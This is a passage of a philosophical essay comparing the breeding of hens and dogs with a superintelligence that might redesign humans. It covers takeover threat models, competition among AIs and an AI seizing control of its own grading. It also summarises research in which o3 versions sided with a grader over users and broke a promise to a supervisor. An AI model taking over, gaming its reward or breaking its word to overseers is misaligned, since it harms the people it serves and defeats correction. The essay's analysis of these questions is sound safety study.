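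The Nuffield Council recommended that all commercial breeders adopt standards, with independent oversight, that rule out breeding animals "merely" to help them cope with bad living conditions, or in ways that leave them less able to enjoy their lives. Under a proposed traffic-light system, commercial farms would not use animals in the red category, whose bred-in traits make a good life difficult. The council suggests that this category might include fast-growing meat chickens, which ordinary breeding produced. Slides on the report also reject gene editing where it would entrench damaging practices. The slides are on the website of the APPG on Science and Technology in Agriculture, a cross-party group of British parliamentarians.

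It is sometimes hard to tell whether "merely" applies. A pig that resists a serious virus is better off in almost any farming system, but its resistance might also let a farmer keep more pigs in the same shed. Resistance to bird flu is easier to defend, because wild birds spread the disease to free-range flocks too.

English law is narrower than the council's standard. The *Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act 2023* covers edits that traditional breeding could also have produced. Anyone who wants to market such an animal must declare that they don't expect the edited trait to harm the health or welfare of the animal or its offspring, and supply a risk assessment. A welfare advisory body then reports on whether the applicant has identified the traits and assessed the risks properly, and the Secretary of State decides whether the animal can be marketed.

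A line of chickens that lost nearly a third of its chicks to blindness should fail this test. But a hen changed only to stay calm in a crowd might well pass, because her calmness doesn't harm her. The crowding might harm her, but the declaration covers only the trait. Ministers could close or widen this gap, since section 25 of the Act lets them specify when a trait counts as harming welfare.

The gap hasn't mattered in practice yet. In March 2025, a minister said research on the welfare declaration was continuing but the government had not decided whether to bring in the rules for animals (Parallel Parliament, *Draft Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Regulations 2025 Debate*, 2025). The regulations that took effect that November implemented the Act only for plants (Mondaq, *A milestone for precision breeding*). The APPG has pressed for a timetable for animals, citing work on disease-resistant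 poultry and pigs. The Food Standards Agency's June 2026 guidance, *Precision breeding*, lists no precision-bred animals authorised for sale as food.

The system may not last long enough to settle the question. A new UK-EU agreement on trade in food, animals and plants will apply from 1 March 2028, according to the UK Government's *UK-EU SPS agreement information for businesses*. Morrison (2026), in *Has agri-food innovation taken a bullet?*, reports that England's precision breeding rules will stay until 2028 but that their future is uncertain after that, because the EU is introducing a more restrictive framework.

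The council's standard is more useful for judging an AI. It condemns adapting an animal to bad conditions even when the adaptation works perfectly and the animal feels better. The natural justification is that people control the conditions and could improve them. A superintelligence would control far more of a human's conditions than any breeder controls of a hen's.

### What a superintelligence could afford

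In the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano guesses that killing humanity would increase an AI's resources by roughly a billionth to a trillionth. He puts a trillionth of humanity's resources at $100 a year, and thinks most societies would pay far more than that for all sorts of goals, including helping aliens and treating fictional characters well. He expects that sparing humanity would mainly delay the AI, since keeping the Earth livable while it built its industry might slow it down by about a month.

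Christiano thinks an AI takeover would have about an even chance of killing billions of people. But he argues that sparing them would take too few of the AI's resources for that to be its reason for killing them.

His estimate covers survival on a livable planet, and giving people everything they want would take more resources. But a billionth of the Sun's output is about twice the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and humanity currently uses only about a ten-thousandth as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun. An AI with many stars could make everyone very comfortable with a tiny fraction of its energy.

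An AI that need not take living conditions as fixed loses the main excuse for redesign. Sandøe and colleagues put the burden of proof on the objector when a fix works and nothing better is available, but a superintelligence would nearly always have something better available. It would be close to the position imagined in ideal theory, where one can create an arrangement by fiat. So a person can consistently accept disenhanced hens as the least bad option and reject redesigned humans. Step 6 of the comparison fails for anyone, including Shriver, who accepted the hens only because the farm wasn't going to change.

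Redesign could still be permissible on some views. Suppose that an altered person would be as well off as one whose surroundings had improved, setting aside whether her old or new values should decide that. On the welfare-only view, the AI does her no wrong by choosing the method that uses fewer resources, and what matters is how it uses the resources it saves. If it uses them to give other people good lives, the redesign may be the better choice. If it uses them to make paperclips, it has wasted them, but it still hasn't made her worse off.

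Some wants also can't be satisfied with any quantity of resources. Two violinists who each want to be the best in the world can't both succeed. Someone who wants a particular person to love them may need that person to change. In these cases the conditions are about as fixed as the farmer's barn, and the AI can only leave the want unmet or alter or deceive somebody. Unmet wants of this kind might cause a large share of human unhappiness once nobody was hungry or ill.

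### An example with costs

Even a rich AI could have a reason to redesign people, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a woman's wants exceed what she has by 10 points. Supplying one point of what she wants takes 5 units of resources, and removing one point of wanting takes 1 unit.

On a farm, the only option is to remove the animal's wants. An AI could either remove a person's wants or supply what she wants. With only 10 units, it could close 2 points of the gap by supplying what she wants, or all 10 by removing her wants. If it cares only about the size of the gap, it will remove them. With 30 units, it could close the gap by supplying 5 points and removing the other 5. With 50 units, it could supply everything and leave her as she is.

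Once the AI has 50 units, lack of resources no longer forces it to change her. But removal still takes only 10 units, which saves 40. The AI will supply what she wants only if it counts altering her as bad in itself and weighs that at more than 4 units per point, the difference between the two options.

Abundance therefore leaves step 3 of the comparison intact, because altering the person still achieves the same improvement with fewer resources. But it casts doubt on step 4, the claim that a party that cares only a little will choose that option, because the farmer has to choose it and the AI could easily spare the resources not to.

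The resources needed to satisfy or remove a want would also differ from want to want. Warming a house is probably easier than changing how a brain responds to cold, so step 3 would fail for warmth. An AI might satisfy the wants that take few resources and remove those that take many, leaving people warm and well fed but with no wish to travel. If satisfying a want takes 5 units of resources every year, while removing it takes 1 unit once, satisfying it for a century takes 500 times as much as removing it.

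So far, the AI could do no better than close the gap, but some measures of welfare have no such limit. Suppose the AI wants as much pleasure as possible, and can add a point by using 5 units of resources to improve the woman's surroundings or 1 unit to adjust her brain. Adjusting her brain then produces five times as much pleasure, whether the AI has 10 units or 10 billion. No amount of resources makes the two methods equally good, because the AI can always add more pleasure.

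### When wealth makes the saving trivial

Whether the 40 units matter to a very rich AI depends on what else it could do with them. Suppose each doubling of its resources is worth the same amount to the AI. If it has R units, and R is large, the value of saving 40 is roughly proportional to 40/R. The saving is worth about a thousand times less to an AI with a million units than to one with a thousand. If the AI is even faintly reluctant to alter people, and its reluctance doesn't shrink as it gets richer, then above some level of wealth it will leave the woman alone. An AI with no such reluctance will take the saving however small it becomes.

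Now suppose that the AI turns every spare unit into one more paperclip and values each paperclip as much as the last. Forty units are then worth 40 paperclips to it, however much it owns. Its reluctance to alter the woman would always have to outweigh those 40 paperclips, so getting richer doesn't make the AI more likely to leave her unaltered.

Wealth also doesn't help if the AI uses it to create more people. Egg companies can be very profitable and still crowd their hens, because the space they save on one hen will hold another. An AI that aimed to create as many satisfied humans as possible would have a similar reason to limit the resources it used on each person, however large its total budget became. It could create five people with a 10-point gap and remove their wants with the resources needed to supply one, ignoring the resources needed to create them.

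The form of the weak welfare term matters too. If the AI sets aside a fixed share of its resources for humans, it can't use savings from that share for its other goals. Once the share is large enough to close everyone's gap, the AI gains nothing by saving, and even a slight reluctance to alter people is enough to stop it from doing so. If the AI instead gives human welfare a small weight and its other goals compete for the same resources, it always has another use for what it saves. Both kinds of AI care a little about humans, but the first is much less likely to redesign them to save resources.

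Christiano argues that so few resources are at stake that even tiny preferences about humans would outweigh them. This is encouraging if the AI has a tiny preference for leaving people as they are, but less so if it slightly prefers calmer people, since it could easily act on that preference too. Soares expects that a slightly caring AI would edit humans to suit its own tastes. His expectation doesn't depend on scarcity, so abundance doesn't refute it.

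### Competition among AIs

All of this assumes that one AI, or a group acting together, controls the resources. If many AIs compete, they may face limits like the farmer's. An egg producer who spends three dollars a hen on extra space may lose customers to one who doesn't, even if both would prefer roomier barns. Likewise, an AI that uses some of its resources to help humans may lose ground to one that uses everything for growth. If AIs also build their own successors, those that care least about humans may build the most, and a slight concern for humans could disappear over generations.

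The strength of this argument depends on the form the competition takes. Suppose two AIs double their resources every year, but one also gives up a billionth of its resources each year for humans. After a thousand years, it is only about one part in a million behind, so under steady growth such a small sacrifice is hardly a disadvantage.

A race between AIs is much more dangerous. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Growing a few days faster gains very little for AI society as a whole, but it can win one AI a much larger share of the total. He estimates that keeping the Earth livable would delay an AI's growth by about a month, which could be fatal to an AI in a race even though it would be negligible for one with no rivals.

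A race of this kind could produce the closest human equivalent of a disenhanced hen. If the AIs' industry ruined the climate, and one of them still cared slightly about people, it might adapt them to the heat instead of slowing down. But it might instead move people into shelters, which could be quicker than redesigning their bodies, and Christiano fears that the competitors would let people die.

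Humans might also create competition for an AI. Soares argues that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and that killing them would be easier than watching them. An AI that wanted to keep them alive might remove their interest in building machines, though this would protect the AI and have little to do with their welfare. One commenter replies that watching them would be easy, since even several superintelligent guards for every person would use little energy compared with what a human body needs.

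Competition between AIs might not last. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead. If there were several AIs, they would all lose by wasting resources on a race, and very capable ones might find ways to avoid it. They might inspect each other's code to check that promises were sincere, or merge their goals into a compromise that each preferred to fighting. An AI that cared slightly about humans could ask the others to protect humans as part of the deal, and they would have little reason to refuse because doing so would take few resources.

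A patient AI could compete as ruthlessly as its rivals and help humans once it was secure. But that would only work if humans still existed, or if there were records good enough to bring them back.

These replies are weakest on timing. AIs may become good at making agreements only after several generations of competition, by which time none of them may care about humans enough to ask for anything. Farmers have an advantage because a government can stop some of the competition for them. If Britain banned cages, no British egg producer could undercut another by using them, although producers abroad still could. AIs would need to create an equivalent while at least one of them still cared what happened to people.

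## Does the comparison fail because an AI's motives would differ from a farmer's?

Most of the motives that an AI might plausibly have towards humans would give it a reason to change them, even if those motives differed from a farmer's. An AI with no rivals and plenty of resources would redesign people only if that achieved something it wanted. Farmers want meat, eggs and money, and it is hard to think of a product that a superintelligence would need from humans. But people also alter the animals they keep for company, so wanting a product is not the only reason to change another species.

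### Why a meat company would pay for disenhancement

Henschke, who thinks there are better ways to reduce suffering than disenhancement, also argues that nobody can properly judge an action without knowing the reason for it, and that the setting helps to reveal the reason. He borrows an example from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, in which a man called Jack drives hundreds of kilometres to Chicago, visits his mother and buys some paperclips. Jack presumably went to see his mother, given the length of the drive. Similarly, Henschke argues that a meat company that already keeps animals in conditions that make them suffer is probably not paying for research into disenhancement for their sake. He concludes that the purpose is to make more meat or money while reducing criticism.

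*Making Better Sense of Animal Disenhancement* accepts this account of the company, at least for the sake of argument, but objects when Henschke attributes the same reason to everyone who works on the project. The company's aims limit what a scientist can work on, but she may still choose disenhancement because she wants animals to suffer less. Similarly, the fact that Jill is a soldier explains why shooting an enemy is one of her options, but not why she shoots.

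This seems right about the scientist, but the company decides which animals go into the barn. Suppose one new strain of hen suffers less, and another suffers as much as before but doesn't show it. The scientist would reject the second strain. The company might like both equally, because its critics respond to what they can see. Motives therefore help to predict which strain the company will buy, even though good intentions don't in themselves make a hen better off.

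So step 1 of the comparison, that the stronger party cares a little about how the weaker one fares, is only partly true of farming. Some customers, campaigners and scientists care, and the company responds to them without necessarily caring itself. An AI with a weak welfare term would have both the concern and the power to act on it.

Schultz-Bergin adds the qualification that paperclips might be reason enough for Jack to go to Chicago if he could get there in five minutes. Effort matters in a similar way to redesign. Breeding a new strain of hen takes years, so anyone who does it presumably has a substantial reason. A superintelligence could perhaps alter people with very little effort, so we could infer little about how much it cared from the size of the alteration.

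### Four motives an AI might have

An AI might want to use humans for something, as the meat company uses hens. It could then make people hardier or more docile to get more out of them, and it wouldn't need to care how they fared, so step 1 would fail. But such an AI would more likely replace people with machines than redesign them.

An AI might instead have tastes about what humans should be like, much as some people prefer dogs with floppy ears. Step 1 fails here too, because the AI cares about what people are like rather than how well their lives go. Yet this AI would redesign people more readily than a farmer would. According to steps 3 and 4, a party that cares only a little will choose the way of improving lives that takes fewer resources, but this AI wants altered humans whether or not their lives improve. It also couldn't defend altering humans as Shriver defends disenhancing livestock,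 by saying that the altered creatures suffer less.

The comparison fits best if the AI wants to raise human welfare as the AI defines it. That motive makes steps 1 and 2 true. Whether the AI then alters people depends on its definition and on how many resources it would need to give them what they want instead.

Step 2 fails if the AI is kind to people on their own terms, because it no longer measures improvement by its own standard. Calming a woman who doesn't want to be calmer would not count as an improvement, however easy it was. A kind AI might still cure someone's fear of flying if asked, but nobody worries about that sort of redesign.

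An AI could have several of these motives at once, and even fairly strong kindness might not protect people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI gives 5 points to a woman getting what she wants and 3 points to her being calm, and that she wants to keep her temper. Leaving her alone scores 5, and calming her against her will scores 3. But calming her and also making her glad to be calm scores 8. So the AI redesigns her even though it cares more about her wants than about its own tastes, and its concern for her wants leads it to change those as well as her temper. It would leave her alone if it counted only the wants she had before it interfered.

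### Pets and wild animals

Pets may be a better guide to an AI's behaviour than livestock, because people don't keep pets for what they produce. Schultz-Bergin mentions that writers have also discussed disenhancing pets, probably for different reasons.

People love dogs and have altered them enormously. Breeders gave pugs flat faces, which many owners find charming but which make it hard for the dogs to breathe. Owners have their pets neutered to protect the animals' health, prevent litters and make them quieter. A family in a small flat may choose a breed that needs little exercise because a placid dog is cheaper than a garden, so step 3 of the comparison can happen outside farming.

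The same owners often show kindness on the dog's terms. Someone who buys a dog a winter coat will usually take it off if the dog hates it. But that dog may be a pug, and owners can pay close attention to what their own dog wants without considering what dogs in general would want to be like, if dogs could have a view about it.

A superintelligence could presumably produce a flat-faced dog that can breathe properly. This would remove the most obvious harm in dog breeding, but not the practice of deciding what dogs should be like.

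Wild animals, like humans, have lives of their own before anybody manages them. People mostly leave them alone, except when they want the land. The parasites and mosquitoes that Soares and Yudkowsky discuss show only what people might change if they had more power, so they are weaker evidence than what breeders have already done to dogs. The way people treat wild animals also shows that caring about a species differs from caring about its members. One commenter on Soares's work observes that people go to great lengths to protect endangered species but do almost nothing about what individual animals want. An AI that valued humans in this way might maintain a healthy population and take little interest in anyone's wishes.

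Pets seem the best guide to motives, because people have power over them, mostly mean them well and need no product from them. The prediction that an AI would redesign humans is more plausible when based on pets than on livestock. Livestock are still the better comparison for an AI that adapts people to harsh conditions.

Schultz-Bergin suggests that disenhancement may trouble people because it treats animals as mere commodities. He draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who argues that there are several ways to value things, and that some things call for respect rather than use. That could explain the unease about blind hens. But hardly anyone objects to breeding healthy Labradors to be good-natured, while most people would object if an AI did the same to humans, even out of affection. Since the motive could be the same in both cases, something else must explain why people react differently.

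### Christiano and Soares on kindness

The comments under Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* include a long exchange from 2023 about whether an AI would be kind. Soares had argued that AIs would not automatically share the human ideal of valuing many different kinds of minds. Christiano did not dispute this, but he objected to the suggestion that an AI would care so little about humans that it would just kill them.

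By "kindness", Christiano meant helping whatever weak agents happen to exist to get what they want. He measured it by the share of resources somebody would spend on this, and thought humans would spend more than a millionth. On his account, people care a little about actual cows getting what they want, and kill them because they gain something by it. If people merely liked having cows around, specially designed cow-shaped objects might satisfy them better. He took Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90% confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth of its resources on this kind of help. That seemed strange to him, because the one intelligent species anybody has observed would spend at least a million times more.

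Christiano also argued that a mind with many separate preferences has many chances to be kind. Suppose an AI has 1,000 preferences, each with an independent 1-in-500 chance of being kind. The chance that at least one is kind is 1 − 0.998^1000, or about 86%. If the preferences have the same origin, the chance could be much lower. He doubted that evolution or training would remove such a small amount of kindness, because it takes almost no resources.

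Soares replied that there are many ways to care about what weak agents want, and that few would suit humans. An AI that tried to satisfy a baby's preferences, for example, would have to decide whether to let the baby grow up.

He also doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. If people met a young alien civilisation, he guessed, they would teach it the meaning of friendship rather than simply fulfil its desires or leave it alone. He might pay five dollars to give all fish what they want, but not if the same five dollars could satisfy them in a way that also led them to become more advanced and understand friendship. So an AI may not spend even a trivial amount of its resources on kindness, because there may be something very similar that it likes better.

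This reply is a serious problem for Christiano's argument from numbers. An AI with 1,000 preferences has just as many chances to acquire an opinion about what humans should be like as to acquire kindness toward them. Dog owners are kind to their dogs and also have opinions about what dogs should be like, and those opinions have had a large effect on dogs.

Christiano answered that ordinary kindness includes checking whether the recipients like the help. He conceded that some utilitarians, who want to produce as much total good as possible, might help humans in a way that most humans would consider as bad as murder. But he thought most people would consult the beneficiaries. He asked Soares to imagine a weaker species that can talk, waiting for humans to arrive. One of them hopes the humans will leave it a trillionth of the universe's resources, while another is sure they will impose a transformation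 as bad as death. Christiano thought the second creature was wrong about humans, because people who try to respect someone's preferences usually also respect their autonomy.

Soares imagined aliens whose preferences weren't very consistent, so they would agree to each change and end up in a state they would have rejected at the start. To prevent this, a helper would have to work out at the beginning what the aliens would want after much more thought, and Soares doubted that most AIs would care about doing so. Christiano said that avoiding an outcome as bad as death didn't require anything so elaborate. Another commenter pointed out that a helper who feared getting it wrong could leave the aliens alone.

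Christiano is persuasive about changes that people would hate immediately, but less so about gradual ones. Someone might accept a drug that made her worry less, then one that made her less ambitious, since ambition now seemed to bring only stress, and so on until her younger self would not have recognised her. Even if the AI consulted her at every stage, she would not object. The AI could prevent this by leaving her alone, but it would do so only if it doubted its own judgment or disliked interfering.

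Before the exchange, Soares had guessed that the AI would most likely leave people dead rather than altered, though he wasn't sure he would put the probability above 90%. By the end he had moved "somewhat" towards expecting an AI to keep existing humans and warp them in a direction it preferred, but less towards expecting it to be kind to them. He thought the argument plausibly supported a probability of at least 1 in 1,000 for warping, and did not know where he would end up.

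### Would kindness survive reflection?

Oliver Habryka, who helps to run the forum where the exchange took place, thought it plausible but unlikely that an AI of roughly human ability would care about what existing beings want. He did not expect this concern to last as the AI became more capable and revised its ideas. He compared it to concern for gods. Someone from a pre-modern society might be shocked that future people would do nothing for the gods in the sky or the spirits that make plants grow. Those people would do nothing because they no longer thought the word "gods" described anything real, not because they were callous. Habryka suspected that ideas like "agent" and "preference" might look equally confused to a superintelligence.

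He expected something similar of himself. He did not really know what it meant for a rat to want something, and thought that after enough reflection he might not favour beings alive in 2022 over others who could exist instead. An AI might direct its consideration towards an idealised human. For a language model, this might be a mind much better than people at producing internet text, though he called that example very speculative. If he is right, an AI could start by being kind to people on their own terms and end up preferring a different kind of human.

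Christiano responded that this was really a claim about what humans would do if they thought for a long time, and he did not believe they would abandon 99% of their kindness to existing beings. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, found it implausible that people would decide, on reflection, to end existing lives and use the resources for something better. He could imagine doing this to copies of himself, but partly because his present self would agree to it. He expected to keep alive anyone who preferred to go on existing. He also argued that many people or aliens would make trades and commitments before they finished reflecting, so even preferences that don't survive reflection could have a lasting influence.

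Habryka thought this missed his point because it relied on the conventional idea of a preference, which he expected to break down. In a further reply, a commenter argued that an AI with any kindness at the start would steer its own reflection towards something recognisably kind, since agents don't knowingly put themselves through a process that will horrify them. This is a good reply if the AI can foresee where its reflection will lead, but Habryka expected the process to be chaotic.

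His comparison with gods also has a weakness. The gods never objected when people stopped making sacrifices, but a woman who didn't want an AI to alter her would keep protesting, whatever the AI had concluded about the concept of a preference. The comparison works better for cases that are already unclear, such as what a baby wants.

### Why people don't redesign their friends

In a later discussion of the same question, Thane Ruthenis, who also writes about AI alignment, argued that an AI might take apart its concept of niceness and rebuild it to suit its other goals. He compared this AI to a person who loves their country's culture and can rewrite every detail of it. That person would keep the parts they loved but change much of the rest, and other people who loved the same culture might find the result abhorrent. He thought dog lovers might likewise make dogs prettier, more obedient, less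 aggressive and less messy, and that some people would turn all animals into vegetarians, while others would be content to replace them with robots.

Ruthenis makes an exception for friends. Most people wouldn't want to take their friends apart and reassemble them in a more pleasing form, even with godlike power. If an AI cared about humans the way people care about their friends, it would probably leave humans as they are. But Ruthenis doesn't expect this, because he thinks people learned to care this way over thousands of years. People who were cared for badly objected, and they had enough power to make their carers listen. He suspects that a Stone Age person with the powers of a superintelligence would make their loved ones miserable. He argues that humans would have much less opportunity to correct an AI under any known training method.

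This fits the history of dogs and cows, which never forced breeders to change their plans, but it fits less well with kindness to those who have no power at all. In a related point about theories that trace kindness to culture, Christiano had said that people are also kind to beings who took no part in that culture. Parents have almost complete power over a newborn baby, yet few would want to swap its personality for a more convenient one. Ruthenis could answer that children grow up and complain, and that parents have learned from earlier generations' complaints.

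Friendship may also have depended on people being able to tell when it was false. According to *Niceness is unnatural*, an earlier post by Soares, people who want to make deals but don't really care do less well because other humans can detect them. Soares still expected niceness in a very different mind to be far from the human kind. Humans might also be unable to tell whether a superintelligence really cared about them, and then it would gain nothing by caring rather than pretending.

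Even an AI that copied human friendship exactly might not be safe. One reply to Ruthenis points out that people often stop caring about a friend who betrays them, and that they judge friends partly by how useful they are as allies. Humans would be very poor allies for a superintelligence, so they would need it to respect them as a friend does, even if they betrayed it or were of no use to it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes something close to this in his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. He thinks a key part of niceness is responding directly to others' preferences. If someone doesn't want to die, that is in itself a reason not to kill them, though other reasons may outweigh it. A nice agent also helps others on their own terms when it can do so with little sacrifice. It need not adopt their goals or satisfy every preference. Carlsmith thinks sadists' preferences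 show why a morality based only on satisfying preferences fails.

Carlsmith imagines a group of kind, law-abiding people who spend their money on paperclips and stack the boxes in their gardens. Their neighbours may find this sad but should leave the collectors alone. He uses the term "meddling preference" for a preference about what other people do with what is properly theirs. Few things belong to a person more clearly than her own mind, so an AI that wanted calmer humans would have a meddling preference, even if it wanted this for their own good.

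This explains why good intentions are not enough to make redesign acceptable. A utilitarian with unlimited power might replace human bodies with something that produced pleasure more efficiently, purely out of concern for happiness, while giving no weight to the objections of the people concerned. Carlsmith describes what niceness consists of but doesn't claim that an AI would have it.

His account allows some interference, such as entering a private home to stop a parent from torturing a child. An AI might decide that ordinary grief is as bad as torture and that it has to intervene. But cases like the child's usually involve one person violating another's boundaries, and a widow who refuses to let an AI remove her grief isn't violating anyone's.

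### How training shapes an AI's motives

Christiano saw some reasons for hope in how developers make AIs. They train AIs to imitate humans, who are often kind, and being kind to humans is a good strategy during training. But he found one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped humans while they were not very clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable. If kindness is often a disadvantage in that training, the AI will eventually lose it.

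Training may also produce a motive that the developers did not intend. In reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores a model's answers, and training strengthens whatever earned high scores. The model might learn to do what its users want, or to do what it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what users want, nobody can tell these two motives apart by watching the model.

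Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They trained copies of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers that changed what the copies believed. One copy learned that the grader preferred a certain style of code and that users preferred the opposite, while another learned the reverse. The documents described only what each party liked and never showed an AI acting on those preferences, so the model could not simply imitate an example.

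The researchers then measured how often each copy used the style:

gap = rate when the grader likes the style and users don't − rate when users like it and the grader doesn't

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The comparison needs both beliefs, because a model that knew only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it.

The researchers tested versions of o3 from four stages of a single training run. They used three harmless choices of style, such as single or double quotation marks, and set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. For each stage, they retrained 36 copies of the model. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided with the grader more often as training progressed, whichever party opposed the grader. Its preferences among the other parties changed much less.

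In another experiment, Højmark and colleagues replaced code style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed the tool to finish its task. When the late version believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, it broke its promise 87% of the time. When it believed the reverse, it did so 9% of the time. The early version broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version had already broken its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents, so most of the effect came from teaching it that the grader rewarded honesty. It then usually kept its word, even though it believed that the leadership wanted the task finished.

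To check the method, the researchers trained other models to please a known party. The method usually identified that party, but a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The researchers also tested two models that had learned to cheat on coding tests through training by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. For one stylistic choice, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

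The evidence for a change during training comes from one training run of one family of models, without the safety training that a company would normally add before release. Most of the tasks were short coding tasks, and the increase was smaller and less certain in two of the four main sets. Training on the documents might also have changed the models in unintended ways.

These experiments don't measure kindness, and a model could use the quotation marks a grader prefers and still care about what happens to people. But the results weaken the hope that rewarding kind behaviour in training will make an AI kind, since the AI may learn to care about the reward instead. In one example from the researchers' shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of text indicates that a grader rewards even ones,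 and the model answers 4. The model is behaving less like Schultz-Bergin's scientist than like Henschke's meat company, which treats animals better only as far as this reduces criticism.

What such an AI would do with great power depends on why it tries to please the grader. Højmark and colleagues note that if it does so only to protect some other goal, it has no reason to continue once the grader can no longer affect that goal. If it wants the grader's approval for its own sake, it might try to seize control of the grading. If the graders are people, it could drug them into approving, as in Hiscott's example. Approval would then be a product that a superintelligence needed from humans, so its motive would be much closer to a farmer's than to a dog owner's.

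## Does human consent set the two cases apart?

An AI could get people's approval by altering them. Such approval seems worthless, because we ask people in order to find out what they want before anyone has interfered with them. Farmers who bred blind hens wouldn't have this problem, because nobody asks hens for consent. Consent might therefore explain why people accept breeding Labradors to be good-natured but not an AI doing the same to humans.

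An adult has plans, many of which depend on her remaining roughly the person who made them. She also has authority over her own body and mind. A surgeon who operates on a competent patient after she has refused wrongs her, even if he saves her life. An AI that took away her temper without asking would seem to wrong her in the same way, even if she ended up happier. If a hen has no such authority, step 6 of the comparison, which applies the moral verdict on farm animals to humans, fails.

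### What a hen lacks

Animals do refuse things, as a hen does when she struggles and runs from someone trying to hold her. Pepper and Healey, in *Interspecies Justice*, argue that many animals have a right to make some decisions for themselves, provided that they have a strong enough interest in the decision and are competent to make it. One of their examples is Hubert, a stray cat whom a man named Dan invites indoors during a Canadian winter. Hubert knows that he can come in to get warm and leave when he likes. If he would rather sit in the snow, they think Dan must let him, even though a car or a raccoon might hurt him.

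But Pepper and Healey deny that Hubert can consent to anything. Consenting means intentionally waiving a right, so that an act that would have wronged you no longer does. A cat presumably has no idea that it has rights, so it can't mean to waive one. Wanting something doesn't amount to consenting to it. A patient may want an operation but refuse it for religious reasons, and the doctors must not operate even if she hopes they will overrule her.

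Pepper and Healey think animals can instead assent, by willingly going along with something, or dissent, by struggling, hiding or refusing to move. Assent makes an interaction permissible only if the animal was free to refuse and understood what it was being offered. The higher the stakes, the stronger the evidence of assent has to be.

By this standard, a hen can assent to being stroked but not to a change in her genes or brain, because nothing she does could show that she understood the change. People can respect her will in small matters, but she has no way to authorise or forbid a redesign.

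A hen's inability to consent doesn't make it harmless to alter her. Philosophers have usually held that changing an animal's desires doesn't in itself harm it, because animals lack the kind of autonomy that brainwashing undermines in people. Wilcox (2022), in *The Harm of Desire Modification in Non-Human Animals*, argues instead that such changes can harm animals by bypassing their control and undermining their agency. If so, making a living hen like crowds would harm her even if she enjoyed the barn more afterwards.

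Pepper and Healey also describe a case in which a deadly virus is killing the local cats and Hubert resists being caught. They think it would be acceptable for Dan to catch him and have a vet vaccinate him, because Hubert can't understand the reasons for it. A superintelligence might try to use the same argument to justify redesigning people, since it might have reasons that no human could understand.

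However, patients routinely decide whether to have operations that they couldn't perform or fully explain. They need to understand only what matters to the choice, and a superintelligence should be better than any surgeon at explaining that. The vaccination also doesn't change what Hubert wants, and he can go back to sitting in the snow, so it's a poor precedent for making him into a cat that prefers the sofa.

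### Consent beforehand

Humans sometimes choose to weaken one of their own capacities. *When is diminishment a form of enhancement?* (Earp, Sandberg and colleagues, 2014) defines an enhancement as a change to a person's biology or psychology that improves her chances of a good life in given circumstances. By this definition, losing some of a capacity can be an enhancement. Concert performers take beta blockers to dampen the stress reaction that would spoil their playing. A soldier might take a drug to make his memories of war less intense. A woman who still loves a violent husband might want a treatment to end her attachment.

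If the same definition covered hens, a blind hen that really did fare better in a crowded barn would meet it. So reducing a capacity can't be what makes redesign wrong. A pianist who takes a beta blocker knows what it does, can decline it, and will find that the effect has worn off by the next day. If an AI secretly put the same drug in her water, it would wrong her, even though her hands would be just as steady.

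Earp and colleagues also mention drugs that suppress offenders' sex drive as a condition of parole. An offender may agree to take them only because the state will otherwise keep him in prison, so it is debatable whether he consents freely. Earp and colleagues leave open who should decide on such treatments. They also grant that changing people's surroundings is often better than changing their biology.

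An AI that offered redesign and accepted refusals would avoid the most obvious objection, but it would also have to avoid talking people into accepting. A superintelligence might be persuasive enough to get almost anyone to agree to almost anything. Suppose it could have persuaded a woman to become either calmer or fiercer, whichever it preferred. Her agreement would then depend on the AI's preference and be little evidence of her own.

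Redesign can also be harder to undo than the effects of a pill. In his exchange with Christiano, Soares worries that teenagers might permanently commit themselves to their foolish philosophies if somebody gave them the power. A change to what a person wants is particularly likely to last, because it may remove her wish to reverse it. One safeguard would be to make the change wear off after a year, so that her old self would have to choose it again.

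Consent also covers only the person who gives it. If nine-tenths of humanity voted to become calmer, the AI would have permission to calm them, but not the remaining tenth.

### Presumed consent and the Ashley treatment

Doctors who treat an unconscious accident victim presume she would agree. They rely on what they know about her, so if they find a card in her pocket refusing blood transfusions, they can no longer presume she would accept one. They presume consent only because they can't ask her. A superintelligence could nearly always ask people before redesigning them, so presumed consent would rarely excuse redesigning them without asking.

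A competent patient's refusal counts even when she is mistaken. A woman's refusal to be redesigned would therefore still count even if the AI argued, correctly, that she would agree if she knew more and had thought for longer. If the AI is right, it can explain its reasons and wait for her to change her mind, and it would usually lose very little by waiting.

With some people, however, asking may never be possible. Gunther and Diekema (2006), in *Attenuating Growth in Children With Profound Developmental Disability*, describe a six-year-old girl with severe brain damage, who became known as Ashley. She couldn't sit up, walk or use language, and was fed through a tube, but she smiled and made sounds when people showed her affection. Her parents looked after her at home and feared she would grow too big for them to manage.

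At their request, and with the hospital ethics committee's approval, doctors gave her high doses of oestrogen, which makes the growth plates in the bones mature early. Surgeons also removed her uterus and breast buds to spare her some burdens of puberty. The aim was an adult height of about 4 feet 6 inches instead of an expected 5 feet 4, according to Disability Scoop's *Stunting Growth ‘Ethically Acceptable’ For Some With Disabilities, Group Says*.

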